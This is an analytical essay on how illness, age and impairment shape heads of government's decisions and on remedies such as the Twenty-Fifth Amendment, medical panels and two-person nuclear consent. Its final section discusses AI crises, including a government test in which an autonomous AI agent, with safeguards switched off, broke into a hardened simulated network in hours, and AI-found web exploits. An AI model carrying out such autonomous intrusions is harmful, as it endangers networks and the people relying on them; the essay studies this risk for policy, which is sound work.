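Studying only dead leaders also makes death in office look more common than it is, because the sample leaves out former presidents who are still alive. Among more than 3,000 leaders, living and dead, in a dataset described below, only about 7% died in office of natural causes. Those leaders come from many more countries and a longer period, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

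Wilson and colleagues write that illness "plausibly" impaired the performance of all 15 who left office alive. But they didn't compare these leaders' decisions with those of the others, and severe illness doesn't always lead to bad decisions. When Ariel Sharon, the Israeli prime minister, had a stroke in 2006 and fell into a coma, his deputy took over, so Sharon's incapacity could not distort later decisions. Menachem Begin, an earlier Israeli prime minister, is a more worrying case because he spent his last year in office isolated at home with severe depression.

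A survey based on biographies also repeats their mistakes. For example, the university's summary includes Nixon's heavy drinking during the nuclear crisis of October 1973, for which the evidence is thin. Biographers probably look harder for illness when a leader died in office. This may partly explain why the eight who died in office averaged 3.9 recorded conditions, compared with 2.9 for the 15 who left office alive.

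### How often chance alone finds a sick leader

If 45% of leaders count as ill, a historian who looks for illness behind famous failures will nearly always find some, even if illness has no effect. In that case, each randomly chosen failure has a 55% chance of involving a leader who was not ill, so the chance of finding at least one ill leader among three failures is 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%. With ten failures, it is 99.7%. All three leaders would be ill by chance about one time in eleven (0.45³).

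Writers on this subject tend to pick failures where they already know the leader was ill.

To detect an effect, a researcher has to count successes and healthy leaders too. The invented figures below cover 200 major decisions.

| Leader's condition | Turned out badly | Turned out well | Share that turned out badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 27 | 63 | 30% |
| Not ill | 33 | 77 | 30% |

The failure rate is the same in both rows, so these figures are no evidence that illness did any harm. A book about only the 27 failures under ill leaders could still be quite alarming, even if every detail were accurate.

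If illness raised the failure rate from 30% to 40%, it would matter a great deal, but a study would need about 350 decisions by ill leaders and 350 by healthy ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. With one decision from each of the 51 leaders, a researcher would expect about nine failures among the 23 ill leaders and eight among the other 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

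A crisis can also make a leader ill. A failing war may give a president chest pains or lead him to drink heavily, and illness would then be correlated with failure without having caused it. Comparing the same leader's sick and healthy months removes differences between people, but it doesn't rule out this reverse effect. Researchers can rule it out only by studying illnesses that began before the trouble and for unrelated reasons.

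The choice of comparison group also matters, as studies of leaders' lifespans show. In *Patterns of death in world leaders*, Pyenson, Cove and Brickfield (1998), who worked for the CIA, studied 261 leaders who died between 1965 and 1996. Those who died naturally lived about as long as US life tables would predict, which suggests that holding office did no harm. But leaders are mostly rich and well cared for, so we might expect them to outlive the average American. The health economist Anupam Jena compared about 250 elected leaders in 17 countries with the candidates who lost to them. According to WHYY's *Being a world leader may be hazardous to your health*, the winners lived about two and a half years less. Losing candidates resemble leaders much more closely than average Americans do, so Jena's result is more convincing. Nobody has published a comparison of this kind for judgment, because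 losing candidates don't make a leader's decisions.

### When sick rulers lose power

Illness can also change events without affecting the leader's mind, because other people react to it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, argue that a ruler's key supporters stay loyal because they expect future rewards, which a dying ruler can't provide.

Their reasoning can be illustrated with one supporter, such as a general. The chance that the ruler lives into the next period is h, and the chance that a new ruler would keep the general on is c. If the current ruler is well established and would certainly keep him, a loyal general has a h + (1 − h)c chance of keeping his place. If he helps a rival take power, his chance is c. The advantage of loyalty is the difference, h(1 − c). If c is 0.2, the advantage is 0.8 under a ruler who is sure to survive and 0.4 under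 one with an even chance of dying. The general has more to lose in a dictatorship, where a few insiders share most of the rewards, than in a democracy, where most benefits reach everyone.

To test this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith extended a standard database of world leaders. They used obituaries to classify the deaths of 1,048 leaders who died in office or within ten years of leaving it. They attributed 446 of the deaths to chronic illnesses, such as cancer, that close advisers would probably have noticed. Many obituaries were vague, and the researchers "learned to dread the terms" natural causes and heart attack, because either could describe a sudden death or one that followed years of illness.

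The main analysis covers 1,473 leaders. In the year a leader died of chronic illness, the risk of removal by opponents at home was nearly four times that of a healthy leader. For leaders who died of other natural causes, it was about two and a half times as high. (The analysis doesn't count a death in office as a removal.) The theory predicts this gap because supporters can anticipate a chronic illness, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out equal risks.

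Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested whether the effect of illness differed between types of government and found no clear difference. The evidence is therefore weak for the claim, stressed in the study's abstract, that the danger is greatest in autocracies.

They mention the Shah of Iran as a ruler whose supporters stood aside because he was chronically ill. But he kept his cancer secret, so his supporters could have reacted to it only if they had guessed or heard rumours. Freedman links the Shah's indecision to the illness, and that indecision may also have helped to bring him down. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a leader's illness on supporters from its effect on the leader.

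Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested whether sick leaders govern worse. They reasoned that if illness makes leaders less capable, economic growth should fall as a leader nears death. They compared each country with itself in other years and found that growth was about 2.2 percentage points higher in the year a leader died of chronic illness. They think dying leaders spend more and loosen political controls to keep their supporters.

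This result is evidence against the idea that sick leaders generally ruin their countries, but it doesn't show that their judgment was sound. A finance ministry can keep an economy growing while the president misreads an ultimatum. Extra spending to buy loyalty may raise growth this year and lower it later. Leaders are also more likely to be removed during a slump, so the dying leaders who were still in office may have been those whose economies were already doing well.

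### Older leaders and war

Researchers know leaders' ages exactly, which makes age much easier to study than illness. In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005) examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002. They found that older leaders were generally more likely both to start and to escalate militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. The risk rose most with age in regimes between democracy and dictatorship. But in personalist regimes, where power belongs to one ruler more than to a party or an army, the relative risk of conflict fell as the ruler aged.

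Older leaders may not have caused these disputes. Voters who expect a war might choose an experienced candidate, which would put older leaders in office when wars begin. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, tried to avoid this problem by studying close elections between candidates of very different ages. Luck largely decides who wins a nearly tied vote, so countries that narrowly elect the older candidate should otherwise resemble those that narrowly elect the younger one.

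They found that countries where the older candidate narrowly won were much less likely to engage in military conflict, the opposite of the earlier finding for democracies. The difference was larger in well-established democracies and in presidential systems where the president's party also controlled the legislature. Both patterns make sense if a leader's personality matters more when the leader faces fewer constraints.

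The design deals well with voters' expectations of war, but it doesn't isolate the effect of age, as Bertoli himself has since explained in *Seeing Like a District* (Bertoli and Hazlett, 2025). Close elections can show what would have happened if the same country had elected its other candidate, but not what would have happened if the same leader had been younger, because the two candidates differ in many ways besides age. In the paper's invented example about college graduates, the gap between places that elected a graduate and places that didn't is about five times the true effect of the degree.

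The way elections become close can make this worse. In *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?*, Marshall (2024) counts more than a hundred published articles that use close elections to study politicians' traits. Suppose voters dislike old candidates. A 75-year-old who still draws level with a 50-year-old probably has offsetting strengths, such as experience or a calm manner. Marshall calls these "compensating differentials", and the estimated effect of age includes their effects. The older winners in Bertoli's sample may have kept the peace because they were experienced, and inexperienced leaders of the same age might not have.

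Bertoli and colleagues support their case with examples of young and aggressive rulers. One is Franz Josef of Austria, who at 23 broke with Russia during the Crimean War against the advice of the 80-year-old Prince Metternich. But Franz Josef also declared war on Serbia in 1914, when he was 83. Bertoli and colleagues trace that war to his early blunder. This is possible, but almost any war started by an old leader could be blamed on a mistake from his youth and counted as evidence against young leaders.

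### Why age is a poor substitute for illness

Age is too weak a guide to illness for these studies to serve as evidence about impairment. Kennedy was 44 and on many medicines when he met Khrushchev, who was 67. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared leaders' ages at death with the life expectancy of Swedes at the time, because Sweden had good medicine and few wars. On average, leaders died at about the expected age, but the typical spread was 9 to 14 years, so a ruler of 70 might be close to death or have fifteen healthy years left.

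Being ten years older raised a leader's risk of removal by about 20%, while the risk increased nearly fourfold in the year a leader died of a chronic illness.

Age also brings changes that could improve decisions. Older leaders have usually seen more crises, and people tend to become less aggressive with age. If illness made leaders rash while experience made them careful, the two could cancel out, and a study of age would find no effect even though illness did harm. The studies by Horowitz and Bertoli are therefore useful evidence on whether the choice of leader matters, but they provide very little evidence about the effects of fever, drugs or lost sleep.

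### Whether a mood disorder can help

Nassir Ghaemi argues in *A First-Rate Madness* (2011) that mental illness may sometimes improve a leader's judgment. He thinks that depression makes leaders more realistic and sympathetic, and that mild mania makes them more creative and resilient. He says mentally healthy leaders do better in calm times, but their normal optimism can mislead them in a crisis. He contrasts Churchill, whom he regards as having had a mood disorder, with the mentally healthy Chamberlain.

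Early experimental support for the claim about realism came from *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (1979), by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson. Students chose whether to press a button, then estimated how much control they had over a light. Mildly depressed students were fairly accurate, while the others often overestimated their control. Later work gives the claim much less support. Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies in *Depressive Realism* (2012) and found a difference of 0.07 on a scale like g, which is close to zero. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Amelia Dev and colleagues repeated the original kind of experiment with larger samples and did not find the effect.

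Ghaemi's historical examples have the same base-rate problem as the stories of illness causing disaster. In *Mental Illness in U.S. Presidents Between 1776 and 1974* (2006), Jonathan Davidson, Kathryn Connor and Marvin Swartz judged from biographies that 18 of 37 presidents met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder at some point in their lives. If that is right, we would expect two or three of any five admired presidents to have had one by chance. The diagnoses are also uncertain. Smith and colleagues say only that Churchill "allegedly" had depressive symptoms, and a biographer who knows that a leader saw a danger early may be more likely to describe his gloom as depression.

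Severity matters too. Begin's depression left him unable to lead, and Ghaemi could reply that he means milder conditions. That is reasonable, but he would need to define how mild before looking at how each leader performed. Otherwise, he could explain away any failure as a case that was too severe. Smith and colleagues' more modest claim, that a psychiatric disorder doesn't in itself rule out effective leadership, is easier to accept.

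Lincoln fits the modest claim well, but his success as president doesn't show that he made better decisions while he was depressed. He may have learned from earlier episodes how to carry on when things looked hopeless. In that case, having recovered from those episodes helped him, and a president in the middle of a first severe episode wouldn't have that advantage.

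## Why impaired leaders stay in charge

Woodrow Wilson remained president of the United States for seventeen months after a stroke in October 1919 paralysed his left side. His doctor and his wife hid how ill he was, his Cabinet carried on without him, and nobody managed to replace him. Impaired leaders in other countries have stayed in office in similar ways. They may not notice their own decline, the people closest to them have reasons to hide it, and the law usually relies on those same people for proof that the leader is impaired.

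### What Wilson knew about his own condition

Wilson fell ill in Colorado in late September 1919 while touring the country to win support for the Treaty of Versailles and the League of Nations. Barr and Pappas (2022) report in *Stricken Before Election* that a stroke a week later left him with only partial vision in his right eye. He spent several weeks in bed and never recovered enough to resume his full duties. Yet in the summer of 1920 he expected the Democrats to nominate him for a third term.

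Some stroke patients don't realise that they are paralysed, a condition called anosognosia. The neurologist Joseph Babinski named it in 1914 after seeing two patients who, like Wilson, had lost the use of their left side. According to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, some patients are indifferent to the paralysis, while others claim to have made movements that never happened. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* lists several possibilities, including unconscious denial, loss of feeling in the limb and damage to the mental abilities needed to notice a problem.

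Nobody has shown that Wilson had anosognosia. Brandeis University's *The last days of Woodrow Wilson* reports that he hid his paralysed arm from two senators who visited him on 5 December 1919, so he evidently knew about it. He may still have underestimated what the stroke had done to his stamina and judgment. But according to the University of Arizona Libraries, his doctor, Cary Grayson, and his wife, Edith, had decided not to tell him how serious his condition was. A patient with perfect insight might also have planned a third term if everyone around him kept saying he was getting better.

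### The doctor, the wife and the Cabinet

Grayson announced on 2 October that Wilson was "a very sick man" who needed rest, but didn't reveal the paralysis. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Edith Wilson Kept Herself—and Her Husband—in the White House*, Edith Wilson told callers that her husband had nervous exhaustion but was as sharp as ever, and offered to carry messages to him. She later wrote that she made no decisions about public affairs and only chose which matters to bring to him. Even if that is true, choosing what a president hears about is a large part of running a government.

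Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, called the Cabinet together a few days after Wilson's stroke. Grayson, Wilson's physician, refused to sign a notice of disability and objected that Lansing had no authority to hold the meeting without the president's knowledge. The Cabinet members had no independent medical information, so they sent Wilson their good wishes and went back to work. In February 1920 Wilson forced Lansing to resign for holding Cabinet meetings without him, which probably discouraged others from raising the subject.

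Albert Fall, one of the senators who came in December, was a political enemy who wanted to find out whether Wilson's mind still worked, and he left satisfied. But Wilson's household had time to prepare for the visit, and a short conversation doesn't show whether someone can work through a hard problem for several hours.

Grayson had a duty to keep his patient's secrets, but before the Democratic convention of 1920 he told party leaders that Wilson was too ill for a third term. He was evidently willing to stop Wilson from serving another term, but not to help anyone remove him from office before his current one ended.

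Wilson's stroke may have affected whether the Senate approved the treaty. Approval required a two-thirds vote, and many senators would accept the treaty only with reservations, or formal conditions. Wilson told Democrats to vote against that version, and in March 1920 it fell seven votes short. Before the tour, he had privately given a Democratic senator mild reservations of his own, so he may have been more flexible when he was healthier. The historian John Milton Cooper, in *Breaking the Heart of the World* (2001), argues that the stroke did much to prevent a compromise.

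Others think Wilson had always been like this. Alexander and Juliette George argued in *Woodrow Wilson and Colonel House* (1956) that he had been just as stubborn in earlier fights, including one as president of Princeton University. Edwin Weinstein, who wrote a medical biography of Wilson, blamed strokes for some of that earlier behaviour too. Barr and Pappas also count strokes in 1896, 1906 and 1913, but the ophthalmologist Michael Marmor disputed the early diagnoses in *Wilson, Strokes, and Zebras* (1982). Historians can't agree on how much Wilson changed because they disagree about when he was last healthy.

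### Four prime ministers in New Zealand

*Case studies of health-impaired prime ministers in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Horrocks, Thomson and Wilson, 2025) describes four cases, and in all of them colleagues covered for the leader.

Joseph Ward was 72 and diabetic when he opened his 1928 election campaign with a promise to borrow £70 million, which contradicted his party's policy and astonished its candidates. During the speech he asked his son whether the lights had failed, and Horrocks and colleagues think his diabetes may have confused him. As prime minister in 1929, he promised every fit, registered unemployed man work within five weeks. The number registered rose from nearly 2,500 to 13,000 within a month. His office usually attributed his absences to a cold or influenza, until he had a stroke that October.

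In December 1929 police killed 11 people in Western Samoa, which New Zealand governed. Prime Minister Joseph Ward was ill in bed, and three days passed before the Cabinet agreed to send a ship. But all his ministers and senior officials were away on holiday, so his illness wasn't the only cause of the delay.

Michael Joseph Savage learned in August 1938 that he probably had colon cancer, and put off surgery for a year, at first so that he could campaign for re-election. His deputy, Peter Fraser, announced in January 1940 that Savage was "again in full health", but Savage died that March. Horrocks and colleagues also describe violent outbursts at party meetings, but much of that evidence comes from John A. Lee, a rival for the leadership.

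Norman Kirk hid a series of collapses and blood clots. In April 1974 he was coughing up blood, but he refused to go to hospital because he thought the news would damage negotiations he was conducting. He swore a local doctor to secrecy, and they agreed to call it flu. In August his deputy told people that Kirk had flu again. Kirk died twelve days later, aged 51.

Robert Muldoon, New Zealand's prime minister, was drunk when he called an early election one night in June 1984. He had just had several brandies and an argument with one of his own MPs. His party's leaders opposed the election, and he lost it. The party whip had someone let down a tyre on Muldoon's car so that he couldn't drive home drunk. But the party's available MPs had endorsed the plan, and nobody stopped him from going to the Governor-General to have Parliament dissolved.

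Horrocks and colleagues repeatedly found secrecy, helpful associates and poor decisions, and argued that this pattern justified more research. But they left out other sick prime ministers, such as Richard Seddon, because illness didn't seem to have affected their work as obviously. The study is therefore better evidence of how colleagues hide an illness than of how often illness leads to bad decisions.

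### The inquiries into Joe Biden

American politicians still disagree about whether Joe Biden's aides hid a similar decline. Biden gave up his campaign for a second term after a halting debate performance in June 2024. In October 2025 the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee published a report on his presidency. *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025) summarises the report's main claims, that Biden declined significantly in office and that his advisers and doctor concealed it. The Republicans also argued that orders signed by autopen, a machine that copies a signature, were void without proof that Biden had approved them.

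The claim that aides governed in Biden's place has very little support. Brown and Cappelletti (2025), in *Republicans unveil report advancing contested claims suggesting White House officials enacted policies*, found no concrete evidence in the Republican report that anyone had enacted a policy without his knowledge. Use of the autopen doesn't show that aides governed either, because Justice Department lawyers advised in 2005 that a president may tell a subordinate to sign a bill with one.

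The House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) replied by citing 14 former officials who described Biden as fit and in charge. Ronald Klain, his first chief of staff, said he would not have recommended an early debate if he had doubted the president's sharpness. These witnesses saw Biden up close, but they had worked for him, and admitting a decline would have raised the question of why they had kept quiet. Biden's doctor and two senior aides refused to testify, citing their right not to incriminate themselves, and their silence isn't evidence for either side.

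It isn't even clear whether the criminal investigation into the Biden White House's autopen use is still open. CBS News's *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* cites a source who said in March 2026 that prosecutors had dropped the case because they couldn't find a legal basis for it. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ officials say Biden autopen investigation has not closed despite reports* (2026) reports that Justice Department officials said that same week that it was still active.

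In July 2026 a conservative group released recordings of Biden talking to his ghostwriter in 2016 and 2017 and called them proof of his deterioration. ABC News' *Joe Biden interviews with memoir ghostwriter reveal him discussing sensitive information* (2026) reports that he forgot some dates and details and recalled many others well. The recordings predate his presidency, so they can't show a decline in office. If anything, they suggest that some of his later lapses were normal for him.

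### How Section 4 works

The Twenty-Fifth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1967, solved one of the problems of 1919. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1* (2024), at least two earlier vice presidents refused to take over from a disabled president because they weren't sure he could get his powers back. Section 3 lets a president hand over power voluntarily and reclaim it later. Section 4, which nobody has ever used, covers a president who can't or won't do so:

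1. The vice president and a majority of the Cabinet secretaries write to the leaders of both houses of Congress that the president is unable to do the job. The vice president immediately becomes acting president.
2. The president can write back that he is able to do it. He then gets his powers back unless the vice president and a Cabinet majority object in writing within four days.
3. If they object, Congress has to meet within 48 hours, unless it is already in session.
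4. Congress then has 21 days to decide. The vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of both houses vote that the president is unable to serve. Otherwise, or if Congress doesn't vote in time, the president returns.

If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to bring the president back. Removing him by impeachment is easier, because it takes only a simple majority in the House and then two-thirds of the Senate. The president can also keep sending new letters after losing, which may force Congress to vote again each time.

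Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment requires a vice president, and the office was vacant when Nixon's aides acted without him in October 1973. Congress may give the Cabinet's role to another body, such as a panel of doctors and former officials, but it has never created one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024) points out that a president could veto a bill creating such a body. He could also fire Cabinet secretaries who planned to vote against him, much as Wilson fired Lansing.

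The drafters of the 25th Amendment left "unable" vague in Section 4 so that it could cover emergencies they hadn't foreseen. But one legal scholar has concluded that they didn't mean it to include "poor judgment" or incompetence. Section 4 therefore suits a president in a coma much better than the more common case of one who is feverish, exhausted or slightly too confident.

There are good reasons to make removal difficult. In 1997 Ecuador's Congress removed President Abdalá Bucaram for "mental incapacity" by a simple majority, without a medical examination. Impeachment would have required a two-thirds majority, which his opponents didn't have.

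### Britain and personalist rule

Britain has an equivalent of Section 4 for the monarch but not for the prime minister. Under the Regency Act 1937, three of five named people, including the Lord Chancellor and the Speaker of the House of Commons, can declare the monarch incapable after hearing evidence from doctors. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care with COVID-19 in April 2020, he asked the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, to deputise for him, but no law made Raab acting prime minister.

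In theory, it is easier to remove a British prime minister than an American president, because MPs and ministers can withdraw their support for any reason, without proving that anyone is ill. But they have to know that something is wrong. When Winston Churchill had a stroke in June 1953, his staff and a few friendly newspaper owners kept it secret. His expected successor, Anthony Eden, was in Boston recovering from his own operation, and Churchill stayed on until 1955.

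Under personalist rule, officials owe their positions to the ruler and risk a great deal by mentioning his health. Smith and colleagues give the example of Saparmurat Niyazov, the president of Turkmenistan, who faced no real pressure at home over his increasingly erratic behaviour. They also describe Johann Friedrich Struensee, a doctor who treated the mentally ill King Christian VII of Denmark and became the country's effective ruler, until his enemies had him executed in 1772.

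### Ten minutes, two days or three weeks

A US president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Military advisers may give their opinion but must then pass on the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). Officers can refuse an illegal order, but an order isn't illegal just because the president is feverish or drunk. The *Defense Primer* (2024) estimates that a president would have less than ten minutes to take in a warning of incoming missiles, review the options and decide.

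The table compares the steps in the Twenty-Fifth Amendment with three deadlines.

| Legal step | Time needed | Ready in 10 minutes? | In 2 days? | In 3 weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president hands over power | Minutes, if the letter is ready | Only if he has already signed | Yes | Yes |
| The vice president and Cabinet take over | No limit, but probably hours or days | No | Possibly | Yes |
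| The president objects, and they contest it | Up to 4 days after his letter | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Congress decides | Up to 21 more days, or 23 if it has to assemble | No | No | Possibly |

Section 4 of the 25th Amendment is too slow for a decision due in ten minutes. The vice president could take over in time for a decision due in two days, but only if the Cabinet already had good evidence and agreed quickly. If the president objected, even three weeks might not be enough to settle the matter, because up to 27 days can pass between the objection and Congress's deadline. The vice president would probably remain in charge during that time, but allies and enemies would know that the president might return within days and reverse any decision.

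### Medical panels and published results

An independent medical panel would spare doctors like Grayson from choosing between a patient and the country. Horrocks and colleagues suggest examining leaders before and during their time in office. Franklin Roosevelt's case suggests that such examinations would sometimes reveal something important. In 1944 his own doctor told reporters that an examination had been satisfactory, although it had found severe heart disease. Frank Lahey, a surgeon who gave a second opinion, wrote in a secret memo that he didn't expect Roosevelt to survive a fourth term, and Roosevelt died less than three months into it.

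Doctors can disagree about a leader's fitness, though. Two of Dwight Eisenhower's heart specialists advised him not to run again in 1956, and one of them gradually lost his place on the medical team. After Eisenhower had bowel surgery that June, a panel of nine physicians concluded that he was fit. He won, had a stroke in 1957 and served out his term. All these doctors were judging whether he would live, which is easier than judging whether he would make good decisions.

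A panel would also wrongly flag many healthy leaders. Suppose it examines 200 leaders, of whom 10 are impaired, and its tests catch 90% of the impaired leaders but wrongly flag 10% of the others. It will flag 9 impaired leaders and 19 healthy ones, so about two-thirds of those it flags will be healthy. These figures are invented, but any test for an uncommon problem has this weakness. A yearly examination also wouldn't detect a fever or a sedative on the night of a crisis.

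The worst danger is that a rival will use a medical diagnosis to seize power. In 1987 Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had seven doctors sign a statement that the 84-year-old president, Habib Bourguiba, was no longer fit to govern. Ben Ali took his place and ruled for 23 years. Bourguiba may well have been unfit, but Ben Ali both arranged the diagnosis and gained from it. A panel would be harder to use in this way if its members served long, fixed terms and were appointed by several bodies.

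Publishing a leader's medical results would make an illness harder to hide, but only if the leader doesn't control what doctors publish. François Mitterrand promised the French regular health bulletins when he became president in 1981. He learned within months that he had prostate cancer, and his doctor, Claude Gubler, signed misleading bulletins for more than a decade.

Leaders might also avoid doctors if they know the public will see the results. Kirk refused hospital treatment even without such a rule. Pilots, who can lose their licence over a medical problem, provide better evidence. In *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (2022), William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 pilots, and 56% said they had avoided medical care in some way for fear of losing it. Pilots with such worries may have been more likely to answer, but the problem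 is clearly common. Publication could be especially harmful for mental illness, because a leader who gets help for depression may be safer than one who hides it. A panel could limit this harm by reporting only whether the leader can do the job.

### A second person's consent

Requiring a second person to approve a nuclear strike is the only one of these remedies that could stop a bad order within minutes, whatever its cause, and nobody would have to diagnose the president. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a version in *The President and the Bomb* (2018), in which the defense secretary would confirm that the order was genuine and the attorney general that it was legal.

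The main objection to requiring a second person to approve a nuclear launch is that it could delay retaliation, or prevent it if an attack killed that person. But the rule could cover only first use of nuclear weapons by the United States. Even under attack, there may be less need to hurry than people assume. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes that American forces could survive a first strike and that no rule requires a president to launch on warning. Some lawyers also doubt that Congress can limit the president's power as commander in chief this way.

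There is no direct evidence about how well requiring a second person's consent would work for a nuclear order. Eden's Cabinet approved the Suez plan, and Muldoon's MPs endorsed the election he called while drunk, so the second person may just agree, especially if the leader appointed and can dismiss them. The strongest case for requiring consent doesn't depend on knowing whether a particular president is impaired. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, base their appeal partly on a reading of Donald Trump's psychology, which invites a dispute that nobody can settle from a distance.

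### Term limits and advance delegation

Term limits reduce the number of years in which a leader can fall ill in office, and they don't stigmatise anyone. A two-term limit would have kept Roosevelt out of the 1944 election. But it wouldn't have affected Wilson, who had his stroke in his second term; Eden or Kirk, who were each in office for less than two years; or Kennedy, who hid his Addison's disease and was in his first term. Term limits also remove healthy leaders with valuable experience.

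Under advance delegation, a leader agrees while well to hand over power in specified situations. This is fast, and nobody has to accuse the leader of being unfit. US presidents already do it before operations. Biden did so in 2021, as George W. Bush had done twice, and got his powers back the same day. Eisenhower went further in 1958 by publishing an agreement that let his vice president, Nixon, decide on his own to take over if Eisenhower was too ill to communicate. The agreement had no legal force, and Nixon never had to use it.

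Preparation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. When a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in March 1981, White House lawyers had letters ready to transfer power. An aide locked the letters in a safe, and Reagan went through surgery under anaesthetic with no acting president.

Advance delegation also depends on the leader noticing the problem, unless the agreement sets a trigger that someone else can measure, such as a fever of 39°C, a dose of a sedative or 24 hours without sleep. A leader might accept such rules more readily than a medical panel, since they would suspend the leader's power for a night rather than end a career. But a rival could exaggerate a fever, and a leader who didn't want to hand over power could hide one. No court has ruled on whether Section 3 allows a president to sign a letter that takes effect only if a specified event happens later.

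## How the speed and length of an AI crisis could worsen impairment

Most remedies for an impaired leader take time, and there may not be enough of it in a crisis. An AI crisis is a sudden danger, caused or driven by AI systems, in which a head of government must make decisions within minutes, hours or days. A very short crisis could begin while a leader is impaired and end before they can recover. A long one offers more chances to recover, but also more days on which the leader could be ill, drunk or exhausted. Nobody has yet studied an impaired leader in an AI crisis, so any claim about how one would decide is an inference from experiments, older crises and recent AI incidents. The incidents are decent evidence of how fast such events move, but almost no evidence of how a leader would think during one.

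A leader's decision time starts when they learn of a problem, which may be long after it began. A prime minister could have a week to respond to an attack that took an hour, but no time to respond to one that built up unnoticed for a month.

| Decision time | Example | What the leader may have to decide personally |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | A warning system that uses AI reports incoming missiles | Whether to believe it and whether to retaliate |
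| Hours to days | AI-driven attacks spread through public networks | Whether to shut down services, whom to blame and whether to hit back |
| Weeks or months | A break-in by an AI system comes to light late | When to tell the public, and what to demand of the company responsible |

### Minutes: a warning of missiles

Garcia argues in *AI in military decision-making* that AI in early warning and command systems could speed up a nuclear crisis so much that leaders feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what is happening. Garcia gives no measured decision times to support this. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* adds that people under time pressure tend to put feelings ahead of facts. It predicts that personalist rulers will do worst, because they surround themselves with loyalists and may have nobody who understands the technology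 or dares to explain its limits.

AI can't shorten an intercontinental missile's flight, though, which takes about half an hour. A US president would have ten minutes or less of that time left after others had detected the missile, checked the data and passed on the warning. Software that did those jobs faster would give the president more time. Garcia's worry is more convincing if both sides use such systems, since each may then feel it has to act before the other does.

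A false alarm during Jimmy Carter's presidency gives some idea of what a leader might face. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, recounts in *From the Shadows* (1996) that a military aide called Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski thought the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He waited for confirmation. The aide called again a minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, and said that other warning systems showed nothing.

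Carter would have had to decide almost as soon as he woke up. In *Effects of Sleep Inertia on Cognition* (2006), Adam Wertz and colleagues found that nine volunteers did worse at adding numbers just after waking from a full night's sleep than after a night without sleep. The grogginess was worst in the first three minutes. So even a healthy, sober and rested president could be impaired for much of the time available to decide.

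Some leaders would already be impaired when a crisis began. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile. Boris Yeltsin, who drank heavily in those years, said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Analysts disagree about how dangerous the episode was, and nobody has shown whether Yeltsin was impaired that day.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This protects against a machine's mistake, but it leaves the decision with a person who may be ill, drunk or half asleep.

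### Hours to days: attacks on networks

An AI agent is a program that carries out a long task by itself, choosing its own steps. The best measurements of how quickly an agent can break into a network come from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in, then had three models from the American company OpenAI attack it without human help.

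Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a test network on all 12 attempts. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure. The model's median time was 15.4 hours, and its fastest was 5 hours and 18 minutes. The previous model took a median of 42.6 hours, and an older one never succeeded. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, an attack that began at seven in the evening would be over by half past ten the next morning, and the prime minister might sleep through most of it.

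Attacks on real networks could take longer or fail. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking by the public version.

The emergency over PHP in October 2026 is a better guide to how such a crisis reaches a government. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had known of some worrying bugs since 2024, but nobody had found a way to exploit them until a team using AI did in 2026.

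In August, the PHP Foundation, which maintains the PHP language, became seriously concerned about critical flaws in it (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). It had struggled for months over how to fix one of them without breaking other software. Attackers first tried to use the flaws on 17 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), and the fixes came out on 21 October. That day, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Britain shut down 32 government services, mostly as a precaution (Dowling, 2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*).

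Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on 22 October that none of the millions of attempted attacks had succeeded. By 28 October, Corvin (2026) was reporting in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network linked to the US government. A president who had heard on the 22nd that the attacks were failing would have had to abandon that view six days later, and sleep-deprived volunteers do badly at this kind of updating.

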